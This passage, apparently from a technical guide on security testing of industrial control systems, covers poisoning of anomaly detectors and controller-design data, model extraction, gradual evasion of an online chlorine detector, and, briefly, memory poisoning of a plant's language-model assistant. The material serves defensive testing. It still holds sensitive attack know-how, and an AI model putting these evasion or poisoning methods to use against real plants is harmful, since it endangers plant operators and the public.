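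Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 kinds of detector on SWaT data, using only records labelled normal. They contaminated the training data in three ways: adding random attack records labelled as normal, adding the attack records most similar to normal operation, and adding noise to genuine normal records. They added or altered records equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the clean training set and repeated every condition with three random seeds, for 429 runs including those on clean data.

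The detectors were scored by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | What it compares | F1 with clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training records | 0.876 | 0.660 |
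| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one set of readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Support vector machine | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Fit to the main patterns in the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |

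The detectors that did best on clean data were often the most fragile. Making 1 per cent of the training data random attack records, about 2,800 among 277,000, halved the LSTM autoencoder's score to 0.440 and cut the nearest-neighbour detector's to 0.335. The isolation forest scored no lower, but it missed 42 per cent of attack records even after training on clean data.

The way the experiment split the data may explain part of the collapse. For every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, the team split the records at random, so records from neighbouring moments of one attack could fall into both the training and test sets. A nearest-neighbour detector would then match an attack record in the test set to a nearly identical one among its "normal" training examples. The test then resembles a case where an attacker has already inserted traces of the planned attack into the historian, and it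 probably overstates the effect of contamination with unrelated attacks.

The stable detectors may also be weaker than these results suggest. None of the three methods searched for the most damaging records, and the noise had a fixed, modest size. PCA detectors did well here, but Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier research showing that deliberate poisoning can distort them. The team also set each alarm threshold using clean data, which a plant with a compromised historian may not have. A plant owner could use the results to choose which detectors to test first, but not to exempt PCA from testing.

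Engineers also use recorded data to design controllers without first writing equations for the process. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) gives a mathematical construction for poisoning those records so that the resulting controller is stable according to the false data but unstable on the real process. The attacker needs to know that the engineers want a stable controller, but not which design procedure they use.

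*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (October 2026) describes an attacker who rescales and shifts the records as they arrive. In its example, the anomaly score used to check the data stayed almost at zero (2.34 × 10⁻²³), but the resulting loop had a spectral radius of 2.674. The spectral radius, much like r above, is the largest factor by which the loop multiplies a deviation at each step in the long run, and the loop is unstable if it exceeds 1. At 2.674, a deviation grows about 137-fold in five steps.

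Both results rest on mathematical models of the process, and a real pump or valve would soon reach its limits. Even so, the results give testers a reason not to accept a low anomaly score as proof that design data are genuine. At the invented plant, a better check would be to adjust the pump slightly at a safe time, measure the response with the independent chlorine instrument, and compare it with the response in the records.

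### Copying a model

To test whether a model can be extracted, testers send it a set of inputs, train a substitute on the outputs and measure how often the two agree on new inputs. They should also design evasion attacks on the substitute and try them on the original, because a substitute that agrees on 99 per cent of ordinary readings may be useless to an attacker if it differs near the alarm threshold, while a less accurate one may be good enough.

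Attacks can transfer between separately trained models. Pan and colleagues trained an attacker against one competition team's controller and used it on another team's. It cut the second controller's survival from 451 steps to 98, while an attacker trained directly against that controller cut it to 186. They conclude that keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defence. Erba and colleagues' imitation attack also worked unchanged on two other types of neural network.

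Querying a plant's detector is riskier than querying a website, because a wrong guess may raise an alarm. Suppose the attacker knows that the invented plant's upper alarm limit for pump speed lies between 50 and 100 per cent. Six queries, each halving the range, would locate the limit to within one percentage point, but several would probably alert the operators. The same queries to a demonstration copy in the supplier's cloud would alert nobody. The testers should therefore record how many queries each type of attacker can make, what the responses reveal, and whether anyone at the plant or the supplier would notice.

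### The ETSI catalogue and testing tools

*Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), from the European standards organisation ETSI, catalogues techniques for testing learned components. The table applies the main ones to the invented plant.

| Technique | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing (a form of mutation testing) | Make many small changes to valid inputs and keep those that activate the network in new ways | Add noise to a day's readings and look for invalid anomaly scores |
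| Metamorphic testing (also a form of mutation testing) | Check a known relation between the outputs for related inputs | If chlorine responds more strongly to the pump, the tuning program should choose lower gains |
| Differential testing | Give two systems the same input and investigate any disagreement | Compare the detector's alerts with those of a simple fixed rule |
| Adversarial attack with full knowledge | Use the model's internals to guide the search | Find the smallest change to the flow readings that stops an alert |
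| Adversarial attack with no knowledge | Use the model's answers, or a substitute model | Repeat the search using only the alerts |

Fuzzing and differential testing come from ordinary software, where testers often measure progress by how much of the code they have run. Researchers have proposed similar coverage measures for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that a set of inputs activates. ETSI warns against relying on these measures alone, because high coverage does not make a network robust. It suggests stopping the test when the model reaches a robustness target set beforehand.

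A model's Lipschitz constant limits how fast its output can change. Suppose the constant is 2, so changing the readings by one unit can move the anomaly score by at most 2 points. If the score is 6 points above the alarm threshold, no change smaller than 3 units can silence the alarm. A failed search for such a change can't guarantee this, since a better search might succeed. For a large network, calculating the constant may take too much computation or be impossible.

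Testers also need a way to decide whether an output is wrong, which software engineers call a test oracle. This can be difficult for a learned component because nobody knows every correct answer in advance. It is easier at the invented plant because the testers know when they have interfered and the simulation records the true chlorine level. ETSI also tells testers to make sure a system does not recognise test inputs and treat them differently.

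The catalogue's main limit for a plant is that it covers individual components but excludes tests of how they work with the rest of a system. ETSI says those tests are needed too. A companion report, TR 103 910, covers more general testing. According to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, that report includes measures of correctness, robustness, bias and security.

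Existing tools have similar gaps. The neural-network fuzzer that ETSI describes has ready-made ways to alter images and text, but testers would have to write their own for sensor readings. Erba's and Ozbek's teams have both published code that helps with water data but does not include another plant's physical limits. For electricity, the open-source simulator Grid2Op lets testers run a controller in a closed loop. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) used it to test a controller against several attacking programs and map which grid measurements were most vulnerable. In most plants, connecting the attack software to a realistic process model will probably take longer than running the attacks.

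### What repeated trials can show

Because results vary, testers repeat each attack and report how often it succeeded. A run of failures is easy to overrate. Suppose an attack fails in all of 60 independent trials. If its true chance of success is p, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The 95 per cent upper bound is therefore about 4.9 per cent per attempt. If the true chance were higher, 60 straight failures would occur less than one time in twenty. But an attacker may try more than once, and at 4.9 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.951¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 attempts is below 5 per cent, testers would need about 5,840 straight failures.

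The contractor's attack in the earlier test succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, which by the same arithmetic gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 62 to 97 per cent. None of the 20 runs without interference failed, but the natural failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. The test is therefore strong evidence that the attack works but rather weak evidence that the plant is reliable without it. In Erba's live trial, concealment succeeded against all four disturbances that the detector had otherwise caught. Even if those four were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 47 per cent.

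Runs on a test bench are often not independent. Testers restore the saved state before each run, so if the simulation has no random element, 60 runs are one trial repeated 60 times. They need to change any random seeds between runs and vary the water flow, temperature and sensor noise over the range the plant experiences.

Runs made under the same conditions may not be independent. Suppose the testers do ten runs on each of six days, and each day's water quality decides whether the attack can work. They then have only six independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 4.9 to 39 per cent. The report should therefore state both the number of runs and the conditions they shared.

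These bounds all assume that future attempts resemble the trials, so they do not cover an attacker who studies failed attempts to choose the next input. Suppose an attacker can set each of three sensors to any of 100 values, and ten of the million possible combinations silence the detector. Sixty random trials have only a 0.06 per cent chance of hitting one of the ten. A search that follows small falls in the anomaly score might find one in a few hundred attempts, and the attacker could then use it every time.

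The grid controller lasted 104 steps under random attacks and 7 under a trained attacker, so random trials can greatly understate what a deliberate attack can do. They are still useful for estimating how often noise or ordinary faults will cause a failure. For a deliberate attack, testers should report the search method, the attacker's knowledge, the number of queries and the number of restarts. If the search finds no successful attack, they can report how extensive it was, but they can't convert that into a probability that the plant is safe.

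## Why one test does not cover a system that changes

Sixty failed attacks put an upper limit on the estimated chance of success only if the real attacker faces the same system the testers did. At the hypothetical water plant, the system may be different within an hour, when the tuning program next writes new gains to the PLC. Whether a test result still holds after such a change depends on what changed and what the result relied on.

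### Random output and changing behaviour

The assistant's language model is partly random, so it may mention a chlorine warning in one summary and omit it from the next even though nothing in the assistant has changed. If the chance of an omission stays constant, testers can estimate it more closely by repeating the request more times. They also need to record the conditions, because the output can vary with the model's sampling settings, the documents it retrieves and the earlier conversation, as Allahbakhsh and colleagues note.

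Behaviour can also change without any randomness. A detector that keeps a running average follows a fixed formula, so two copies that start alike and receive the same readings will always agree. Yet the detector may reject a reading in March and accept the same reading in July, because the readings in between have moved its average. A thousand extra trials in March would not reveal this, since they would all test the detector as it was in March.

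Testers can separate randomness from change by saving the system's state. If they restore the same state before every run, keep the inputs the same and still get different results, the cause is randomness. To look for change, they run the same inputs on states saved on two dates. If the assistant omits the warning in 3 of 100 runs with its March state and 6 of 100 with its July state, chance could easily explain the difference. If the counts are 3 and 20, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand.

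### Kinds of change after installation

Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019), in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe how self-adaptation moves change from development into operation and makes the system responsible for it instead of the engineers. They say engineers can collect evidence in advance about parts that uncertainty barely affects, but evidence about the other parts has to come from the running system. The table makes a similar division for seven kinds of change, some of which also occur in systems that do not adapt.

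| Change | Findings that usually survive | Findings that may lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Drift around a fixed model | How the model responds to a given input | How often it misses attacks or raises false alarms |
| Periodic retraining | Who can alter the training data | Which inputs fool the model, and how often it errs |
| Online learning | How fast the model learns, and from which readings | Which readings it accepts |
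| Self-tuning control | What the tuning program may write to the PLC | Whether the loop stays stable under a given attack |
| Structural self-adaptation | Attack paths whose every step is still in place | That no attack path exists |
| Firmware or model replacement | How the physical process responds to its actuators | Weaknesses found in the old version, or their absence |
| An assistant's growing memory | How the assistant answers with an empty memory | How it answers the operators who use it every day |

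Drift can make a fixed model useless. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two datasets, recorded at different times on the same testbed, that differed enough to make a detector trained on the older one useless. An attacker can also cause drift. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who adds a slowly growing error to a drone's motion sensors, or irregular delays to its control loop, without changing the firmware. The drone still flies stably at first, so a short test then could easily miss the attack.

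When a model is retrained periodically, one bad batch of data may be enough to spoil the new version, as the contamination experiment by Ozbek and colleagues showed. The team also mentions three causes that don't require an attacker: missing labels, misaligned event times and carelessly merged exports. Any of these could put records of an old incident into the "normal" data for the next model.

Self-tuning changes how the plant reacts to an attack. The chlorine loop stays stable with gains up to twice their normal value. If the testers forge readings that exaggerate every movement away from the set point by half, the PLC reacts 1.5 times as strongly as it should, but the chlorine level still settles. Some weeks later, the plant draws water in which chlorine responds weakly to the pump, and the tuning program raises the gains to 1.4 times normal. When the operators switch back to the usual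 source, the high gains remain until the next hourly run. The same forgery before that run makes the PLC react 2.1 times as strongly as normal (1.4 × 1.5), and the swings in the chlorine level grow.

Structural self-adaptation adds, removes or reconnects parts while the system runs. Pasquale, Ramkumar and colleagues (2023), in *Sustainable Adaptive Security*, argue that existing adaptive security systems deal only with threats from changes their designers foresaw. Their example is a home with a smart lock, whose security depends partly on the assumption that trusted devices on the wireless network will not let a stranger in. The tenant then adds a smart speaker and allows it to control the lock. If the speaker obeys ultrasonic commands, which people cannot hear, an outsider may be able to open the door. The lock has not changed, so retesting it alone would give the same result.

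New firmware can remove an old weakness, introduce another or restore default settings. For example, a finding about the Siemens S7-1500 replay flaw no longer applies once the owner installs the fix. Owners usually know about firmware they install themselves, but Weyns and colleagues point out that third-party components may change without notice. The invented plant's assistant runs in a supplier's cloud, so the supplier could replace its language model overnight without changing the product's name.

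An assistant with a memory stores notes from conversations and consults them later, so its behaviour can change while its model stays the same. Allahbakhsh and colleagues include memory entries among the ordinary interfaces that an attacker can use. If the invented assistant had a memory, in May it might store a contractor's false claim that the outlet sensor reads too high after cleaning, and not use the claim until August, when an operator asks about a high reading. Testers who plant a note and question the assistant the same afternoon might miss this delayed effect.

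### The expiry argument

These cases support a general argument about how long a test result lasts:

1. A test supports a claim about the configuration that the testers examined.
2. The configuration later changes.
3. The property they tested need not survive that change.
4. The test therefore no longer supports the claim about the current system, unless there is a separate reason to think that the property survived.

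"Configuration" here includes the software, settings, connections, learned parameters, memory and the way data is prepared for a model, together with any process conditions that affected the result. A review of 65 papers, *Adaptive anomaly detection for identifying attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025), found that most studies addressed either adapting the model or processing the data, and rarely both. An owner who compared only the model's parameters before and after a change could miss that the readings were now scaled differently.

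A lapsed claim has lost its support but may still be true. The third premise requires only that the property might fail, and an engineer can often answer it with a separate reason to think the property still holds. For instance, new colours on the operator screen do not affect whether the PLC requires a password, so nobody needs to repeat the password test. Weyns and colleagues want safety arguments updated before a self-adaptive system begins any operation that the previous version did not cover.

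An attack that succeeded in a test should keep working as long as every step on its path remains in place, whatever else changes in the plant. But if the testers found no way in, a change anywhere might open one, so an owner has more reason to doubt an old clean report than an old report of a weakness that nobody has fixed.

A patch to ordinary software, such as the gateway's, can outdate a test as thoroughly as retraining a detector can. But a patch has a date, a version number and usually someone who decided to install it, while an online learner changes with each reading under the same version number. Outsiders can also influence how the learner changes by supplying some of those readings, while few of them can influence the contents of a supplier's patch.

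Evidence that a system is secure can go out of date even if the system never changes, because attackers keep learning. Pasquale and colleagues mention a smart lock that did not validate security certificates, which let an attacker intercept its network traffic. Once that flaw was published, no one could claim that the lock had no known weaknesses, even though the lock itself was the same as before.

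Most individual changes are too small to matter, and testing would be pointless if every new reading invalidated the results. But small changes can add up, or push a system past a limit it was already close to. Raising the gains from 1.99 to 2.01 times normal is a change of only 1 per cent, yet it makes a chlorine level that would have settled swing more and more widely.

Testers can still rely on a result after many small changes if they know that the total change cannot exceed the result's margin. For example, a detector that accepts readings within 0.2 of its centre will always reject a reading of 1.8 if the centre must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. If nothing limits the centre, knowing the size of each step is little help in predicting where it will end up.

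### A detector that passes a one-day test

Suppose the invented plant has a second chlorine monitor further along the outlet main, and the PLC does not use its readings. A simple detector takes one reading an hour from this monitor. It accepts a reading within r = 0.2 milligrams per litre of a stored centre and raises an alarm at any other. The centre starts at 1.0 milligrams per litre and, as in the earlier running-average detector, moves 1 per cent of the way towards each reading the detector learns from.

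During a one-day test, the testers make the monitor suddenly read 1.8, which is 0.8 from the centre, so the detector raises an alarm. They restore the detector's state and repeat the check several times with the same result. They report that the detector will warn operators before chlorine passes the plant's upper limit of 2.0.

An attacker with lasting control of the monitor could instead set each reading to the highest value the detector accepts. Each reading is then 0.2 above the centre, so every update raises the centre by 0.002.

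| Updates | Time | Centre (mg/l) | Highest accepted reading (mg/l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| 24 | 1 day | 1.048 | 1.248 |
| 100 | About 4 days | 1.200 | 1.400 |
| 300 | 12.5 days | 1.600 | 1.800 |
| 400 | Nearly 17 days | 1.800 | 2.000 |

After 300 updates, the centre has moved by 0.6 and the detector accepts a reading of 1.8. The testers' result was correct for the original detector, which would still reject that reading. A one-day attack at the normal rate of one update per hour could not have exposed the problem, because 24 updates move the centre by only 0.048.

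Accepting 1.8 is a susceptibility rather than a penetration, because that level is within the plant's permitted range and this monitor does not control the dose. But after slightly more than 400 updates, the detector would accept a reading above 2.0. It could then fail to raise an alarm for an overdose from another cause.

The attack would be much harder to hide on the sensor that the PLC uses. The PLC would keep reducing the dose while the readings stayed above its set point. The real chlorine level would probably fall below 0.5 long before the detector accepted 1.8, and an independent instrument would show the fall.

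### How much of the data an attacker needs

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) analysed this type of detector, which stores an average as its centre and rejects anything outside a fixed radius. They found that if the attacker supplies all the data and the detector's memory holds a fixed number of data points, n, the best attack moves the centre i/n radii in i updates. A learning step of 1 per cent corresponds to n = 100, so 300 updates move the centre three radii, or 0.6 milligrams per litre, as in the table.

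A detector that gives equal weight to every data point it has learned from is harder to move. Its shift is at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is now the number of initial data points. If it starts with 100 points, a shift of three radii takes at least 100·(e³ − 1), or about 1,900, updates. But it also responds less and less to genuine changes at the plant, which defeats the purpose of online learning.

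An attacker may supply only a fraction f of the readings. Suppose the honest readings stay near 1.0 and the detector learns from all of them, even those that raise an alarm. If the centre has already shifted by s, an attacker's reading pushes it up by 0.01·r, and an honest reading pulls it back by 0.01·s on average. The expected shift stops growing when these effects balance:

f·r = (1 − f)·s, which gives s = f·r/(1 − f)

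An attacker who controls half the readings can expect to move the centre by at most 0.2. Raising that limit to 0.6 requires f/(1 − f) = 3, so f must be three quarters. The expected shift approaches its limit but never reaches it, so the attacker needs slightly more than three quarters of the readings to move the centre by 0.6. With 80 per cent, this would take about 690 updates, or 29 days.

Kloft and Laskov proved the same limit, f/(1 − f) radii, for data with any number of variables. They assumed that the attacker always knows the detector's exact state, so the limit also covers less informed attackers. Other assumptions favour the defender. They assumed that honest data come from an unchanging distribution, centred on the detector's starting point and entirely within its original radius, and that each data point has the same independent chance of coming from the attacker. They also assumed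 that the detector learns from every honest point, however far the centre has moved, an assumption they called "rather artificial" in a 2010 preprint.

These assumptions may not hold at a plant, which probably uses online learning because honest readings change. If the average honest reading rises to 1.15 in summer, the attacker has to add only another 0.45 to reach the same shift, and the fraction needed falls from 75 to about 69 per cent.

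Attackers may also control readings in long blocks. Someone who controls the monitor for 300 consecutive hours supplies only 3.4 per cent of a year's readings, but the detector gives most weight to roughly the last 100 readings, so f is effectively 1 during the attack. Testers who calculated f over the whole year would wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

Kloft and Laskov tested their predictions on real web requests and 20 types of exploit. They calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 per cent of the traffic, depending on the exploit. For the exploit predicted to need 15.2 per cent, a simulated attack succeeded with 16 per cent and failed with 14. These fractions are much lower than three quarters because the exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's boundary, whereas a chlorine reading of 1.8 starts three radii outside.

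### When the detector discards rejected readings

If a detector learns only from accepted readings, an attacker cannot move its centre with one wildly false value, but the detector may also discard the genuine readings that would have moved the centre back.

If every honest reading is exactly 1.0, the detector accepts them all until its centre passes 1.2, then rejects them all and learns only from the attacker. The honest readings pull the centre back hardest just before this point, when the shift is 0.2. The attacker can expect to overcome this pull if f × 0.2 is greater than (1 − f) × 0.2, so any fraction above one half is enough. An attacker with 60 per cent of the readings would move the centre to 1.2 after about 275 readings and to 1.6 after roughly another 330, or 25 days in all. If the detector also learned from the readings it rejected, the same attacker could not expect to move the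 centre past 1.3.

Normal variation further lowers the fraction of readings the attacker needs. If honest readings are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the detector starts to discard the lowest ones, which pull its centre back hardest, when the centre passes 1.1. The average pull from honest readings therefore never exceeds 0.1, so the attacker needs f × 0.2 to exceed (1 − f) × 0.1, which is true for any f above one third.

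The learning rule also affects what investigators find later. If the detector learns from every reading, two weeks of genuine readings bring its centre back from 1.6 to about 1.02, and a repeat of the original test would find nothing wrong. If it learns only from readings it accepts, the centre stays at 1.6 and every genuine reading near 1.0 raises an alarm.

Those alarms make an attack with only some of the readings hard to hide. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analysed a detector that returns to a safe state when it rejects more than a fraction α of honest data. Their upper limit on the expected shift, in radii, becomes

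(f + α·(1 − f)) / ((1 − f)·(1 − α))

If f is 15 per cent and α is 0.5 per cent, the limit is 0.182 radii, compared with 0.176 when the detector learns from all honest data. At the invented plant, a reliable reset would prevent a shift of 0.6 as long as some honest readings still arrived, because the detector would be rejecting all of them well before the shift reached that size.

Somebody has to establish which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, perhaps for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. This suits a busy web server better than a monitor that takes 24 readings a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, such a monitor would take more than eight days, on average, to produce one false alarm. The reset is also useless against an attacker who supplies every reading, because the detector has no genuine readings to reject.

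### Poisoning experiments on industrial data

Detectors at real plants often use neural networks, for which researchers have no equally simple formula. Kravchik and colleagues tested an autoencoder that retrains on new data to keep up with drift. Their simulated attacker knew the model and its retraining schedule but could falsify only one sensor's readings. The system retrained only on data that had raised no alert, so the attacker had to poison the model gradually.

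The team chose seven attacks from the SWaT water-treatment dataset that all used false tank levels to make a tank overflow or run dry. They compared two ways of preparing the poisoned data. One moved directly from normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that raised no alert, and the other used the model's internals to choose smaller steps. The table shows how many attacks the retrained detector then missed. A "sample" is a whole stretch of readings, so the sample counts are not comparable with the hourly updates above.

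| Readings in each sequence the detector examined | Attacks hidden by the direct method | Samples needed | Attacks hidden by the method using the model's internals | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Longer sequences generally made the detector harder to poison, but the direct method still hid six of the seven attacks. The alarm threshold also had a strong effect. At a threshold of 0.2, two attacks that slowly changed the reported water level needed only one or two poisoning samples. The team therefore repeated those two, and a third attack, at a stricter threshold of 0.1, and the table shows those results. One of these attacks then failed at every sequence length except the shortest. With one established detection method, the threshold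 could have been as low as 0.05 on SWaT without false alarms, so the experiment probably made poisoning easier than necessary.

Time also limits the attacker. In tests on artificial signals, Kravchik and colleagues could eventually make the detector accept almost any attack within the range of its output, but many of these attacks needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data. They note that at a real plant, normal drift could cancel the poison's effect before the attacker finished, and an operator would have longer to notice.

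*Can't Boil This Frog*, also from 2020, reports the opposite result, that an autoencoder trained on SWaT data resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in the dataset. The conflict is less surprising given how much the threshold and sequence length affected the other paper's results. Neither paper justifies a general claim that online detectors are safe or unsafe, so testers need to use the settings of the detector they are testing.

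Both sets of SWaT results come from recorded data. In *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) extended the work to a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. They report that dynamically controlled systems are hard to poison, probably because the process reacts to the false readings before the attacker has finished.

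### Testing the learning rule

Testers can sometimes avoid testing every state of an adaptive system by examining the rule that governs its changes and working out which states it can reach. This works for the invented detector because its rule is a single line of arithmetic. The testers could have calculated on the first day that 300 readings would be enough. Kloft and Laskov's theorems make the same kind of calculation possible for a whole class of detectors.

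A result about the rule stays valid longer than a result about one state, but it holds only under certain conditions. If the supplier raises the learning step from 1 to 5 per cent, the attack needs only 60 readings. If a new gateway lets an attacker forge all the readings instead of a third of them, the limit on the shift disappears. The test report should state the learning step and the attacker's assumed share of the data so the owner can monitor both during operation.

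This approach is harder when several components learn at once. Weyns and colleagues note that sources of uncertainty rarely occur independently and that their effects often compound. At the invented plant, the tuning program changes the gains, the new gains change the pump's normal movements, and the main anomaly detector learns those movements as normal. Testers could show that the tuning program keeps the loop stable and that the detector adapts slowly, yet miss a sequence of readings that first raises the gains and then trains the detector to accept the resulting swings. To look for such a sequence, they would have to let both programs learn together on the test bench for as long as a patient attacker might take.

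## Testing and monitoring throughout operation

The tuning program at the invented plant writes new gains to the PLC 8,760 times a year, too often to run a penetration test after each change. The owner can instead repeat selected tests at well-chosen times, monitor the learned components between tests, and limit how much those components can change.

### Ways to renew a test result

The simplest policy is to retest on fixed dates. A yearly test can find changes that nobody recorded, and it lets testers try attacks that researchers have published since the last test. But the gradual attack on the second chlorine monitor took less than three weeks, so it could begin and end between quarterly tests. Fixed dates also help an attacker who learns them, because the attacker could pause during each test. *Can't Boil This Frog* assumed an attacker with similar knowledge, who knew when the detector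 would retrain and timed the false data to match.

A retest trigger is an event that requires a specific test to be repeated. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose testing every change to a model, its instructions, its retrieved documents or its tool permissions before the change goes live. A plant also needs triggers for changes to firmware, control programs, sensors and network connections. A trigger fails if nobody knows the event has happened, as when a cloud supplier replaces a model without notice. A model that learns online updates continuously, so no single change serves as a trigger. The owner has to define one, for instance by requiring a test whenever a detector's stored centre leaves a set range.

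In *Frameworks for testing and monitoring in IoT systems*, Prosvirin, Kharchenko and Ivashchuk point out that IoT devices are often black boxes to their users and that updating many scattered devices is difficult. Some sensors may still run the old firmware for months after a release, so a retest has to cover both versions.

| Approach | Changes it catches | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retest | Unrecorded changes, new attack methods | Anything that comes and goes between tests |
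| Retest after a trigger | New versions, connections and permissions | Gradual or unannounced change |
| Replay of past attacks | The return of a known weakness | A weakness that only the new version has |
| Test of the adaptation rule | Harmful states the system could reach later | A later change to the rule, or an effect of several learners together |
| Monitoring | Gradual change in a measured quantity | Anything without an instrument, and weaknesses nobody has used yet |

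### Replaying past attacks against a new version

Replaying an earlier attack takes little effort because testers already have the scenario. They restore the starting state, repeat the attack on the new version and compare the results. But if they replay only the stored inputs, they may miss attacks that work only on the new version.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, measured how common such reversals are. They took seven image classifiers trained to resist small changes to a picture, treated each as a possible replacement for the others, and attacked them on 2,000 test images. Even when the replacement was more robust on average, roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the images became vulnerable. With one replacement, the share of images attacked successfully fell only from 41.55 to 40.65 per cent, because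 144 images became safe but 126 became vulnerable.

The team searched for a new attack against each model. Replaying pictures designed for the old model would probably have exposed fewer of the 126. Testers should therefore save the attacker's access, the objective and the search method along with the inputs, then repeat the search on each new version.

Checking ordinary accuracy is no substitute for testing an updated model against attacks. When Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned one replacement model to keep the old model's correct answers on unaltered images, its errors on such images fell from 12.89 to 5.35 per cent, but successful attacks rose from 40.65 to 84.05 per cent. Their own training method, which also penalises lost robustness, reduced reversals by only 0.18 percentage points on average. The classifiers in the study differ from one another in design, so a plant that retrains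 the same detector on newer readings may see fewer reversals. This research includes no comparable figure for plant detectors.

### The self-adaptation loop

Software engineers often describe a self-adaptive system as a loop that monitors, analyses, plans and executes. The four activities share a store of knowledge, hence the abbreviation MAPE-K. According to *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025), IBM introduced the model in 2005. It separates the managing subsystem, which runs the loop, from the managed subsystem, which does the system's ordinary work. At the invented plant, the PLC, pump and water are the managed subsystem, and the tuning program manages them:

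- Monitor: it collects the last hour's chlorine readings and pump speeds.
- Analyse: it estimates how strongly chlorine responds to the pump and whether the present gains still suit that response.
- Plan: it calculates new gains.
- Execute: it writes them to the PLC.
- Knowledge: it keeps its model of the process and its past estimates.

This division helps testers locate a fault, since a harmful gain could result from false readings, a bad estimate or an error in the calculation. *A Testing Scheme for Self-Adaptive Software Systems with Architectural Runtime Models* (2018) proposes testing the activities separately and in combination, in three stages: one-way, in the loop and online.

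Testing only the complete system can hide faults. *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms* (2016) warns of error masking, which is likely in self-healing systems because one part may compensate for another's error. For example, if the PLC rejected excessive gains, testers might never notice that the tuning program always sent gains ten times too high.

*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes requirements on the managed system from requirements on the adaptation process. The plant's chlorine range is a requirement on the managed system. For the adaptation process, here the tuning program, testers would measure how long the chlorine takes to settle after a change in the water and how far it overshoots. Cheng and colleagues also want requirements to hold during an adaptation, not just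 before and after it. If the tuning program writes the three gains one at a time, the PLC may run several scans with a mixture of old and new values, and testers need to test that mixture too.

### Perpetual assurances

Weyns and colleagues propose "perpetual assurances", an "enduring process that continuously provides new evidence" that a system meets its requirements. Both people and the running system supply this evidence.

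Model checking examines every reachable state of a simplified model, so engineers usually run it in advance. Runtime verification checks the record of a running system against a stated property, which takes less computing but covers only what has happened. Weyns and colleagues suggest combining the two, with engineers verifying a range of safe behaviour at design time and a monitor checking whether the next change would stay within it.

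The chlorine loop gives a simple case. Let g be the present gains as a multiple of their original values, and k the strength of the water's response to the pump as a multiple of its usual strength. The loop is stable while

g · k < 2

An engineer can establish this rule once, and the monitor then only has to insert the latest values into it before each new set of gains takes effect.

The evidence is reliable only if those values are accurate. The earlier radio attack would defeat this check because the forged readings would make k appear to be 0.4 when the tuning program raises g to 2.5. The monitor would calculate 2.5 × 0.4 = 1 and approve the change. A monitor that used an independent chlorine instrument would find that k was still 1 and calculate 2.5 × 1 = 2.5.

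Weyns and colleagues set ten requirements for such a process. Among them, the process must not disturb the system it checks, people must be able to audit its evidence, and the checking tools must themselves be backed by evidence. They cite methods that limit the work by rechecking only the components a change affects. The paper presents a framework with a case study for other researchers to use, and does not report a trial in a plant.

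### An automated tester that uses the same loop

The self-adaptation loop can also run the test itself. Skandylas and Asplund (2024), in *Automated Penetration Testing*, define a penetration test mathematically and build a tool called ADAPT from the definition. They model the target as components, such as computers, that communicate through interfaces. Each interface gives its users certain capabilities, and a vulnerability may give an attacker capabilities that the designer never intended. The tester starts without this model and uncovers it step by step. The state of the test is

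P = ⟨K, C, I⟩

where K is the set of capabilities the tester has gained, and C and I are the components and interfaces the tester knows about. A scan adds to C and I. Each attack step requires certain capabilities and, if it succeeds, adds others to K. At the invented plant, a scan might reveal the gateway and its login page. A guessed password would then add access to the gateway, from which the tester could scan the plant network. By default, the test ends when no remaining attack would add a capability and no remaining scan would add a component or interface.

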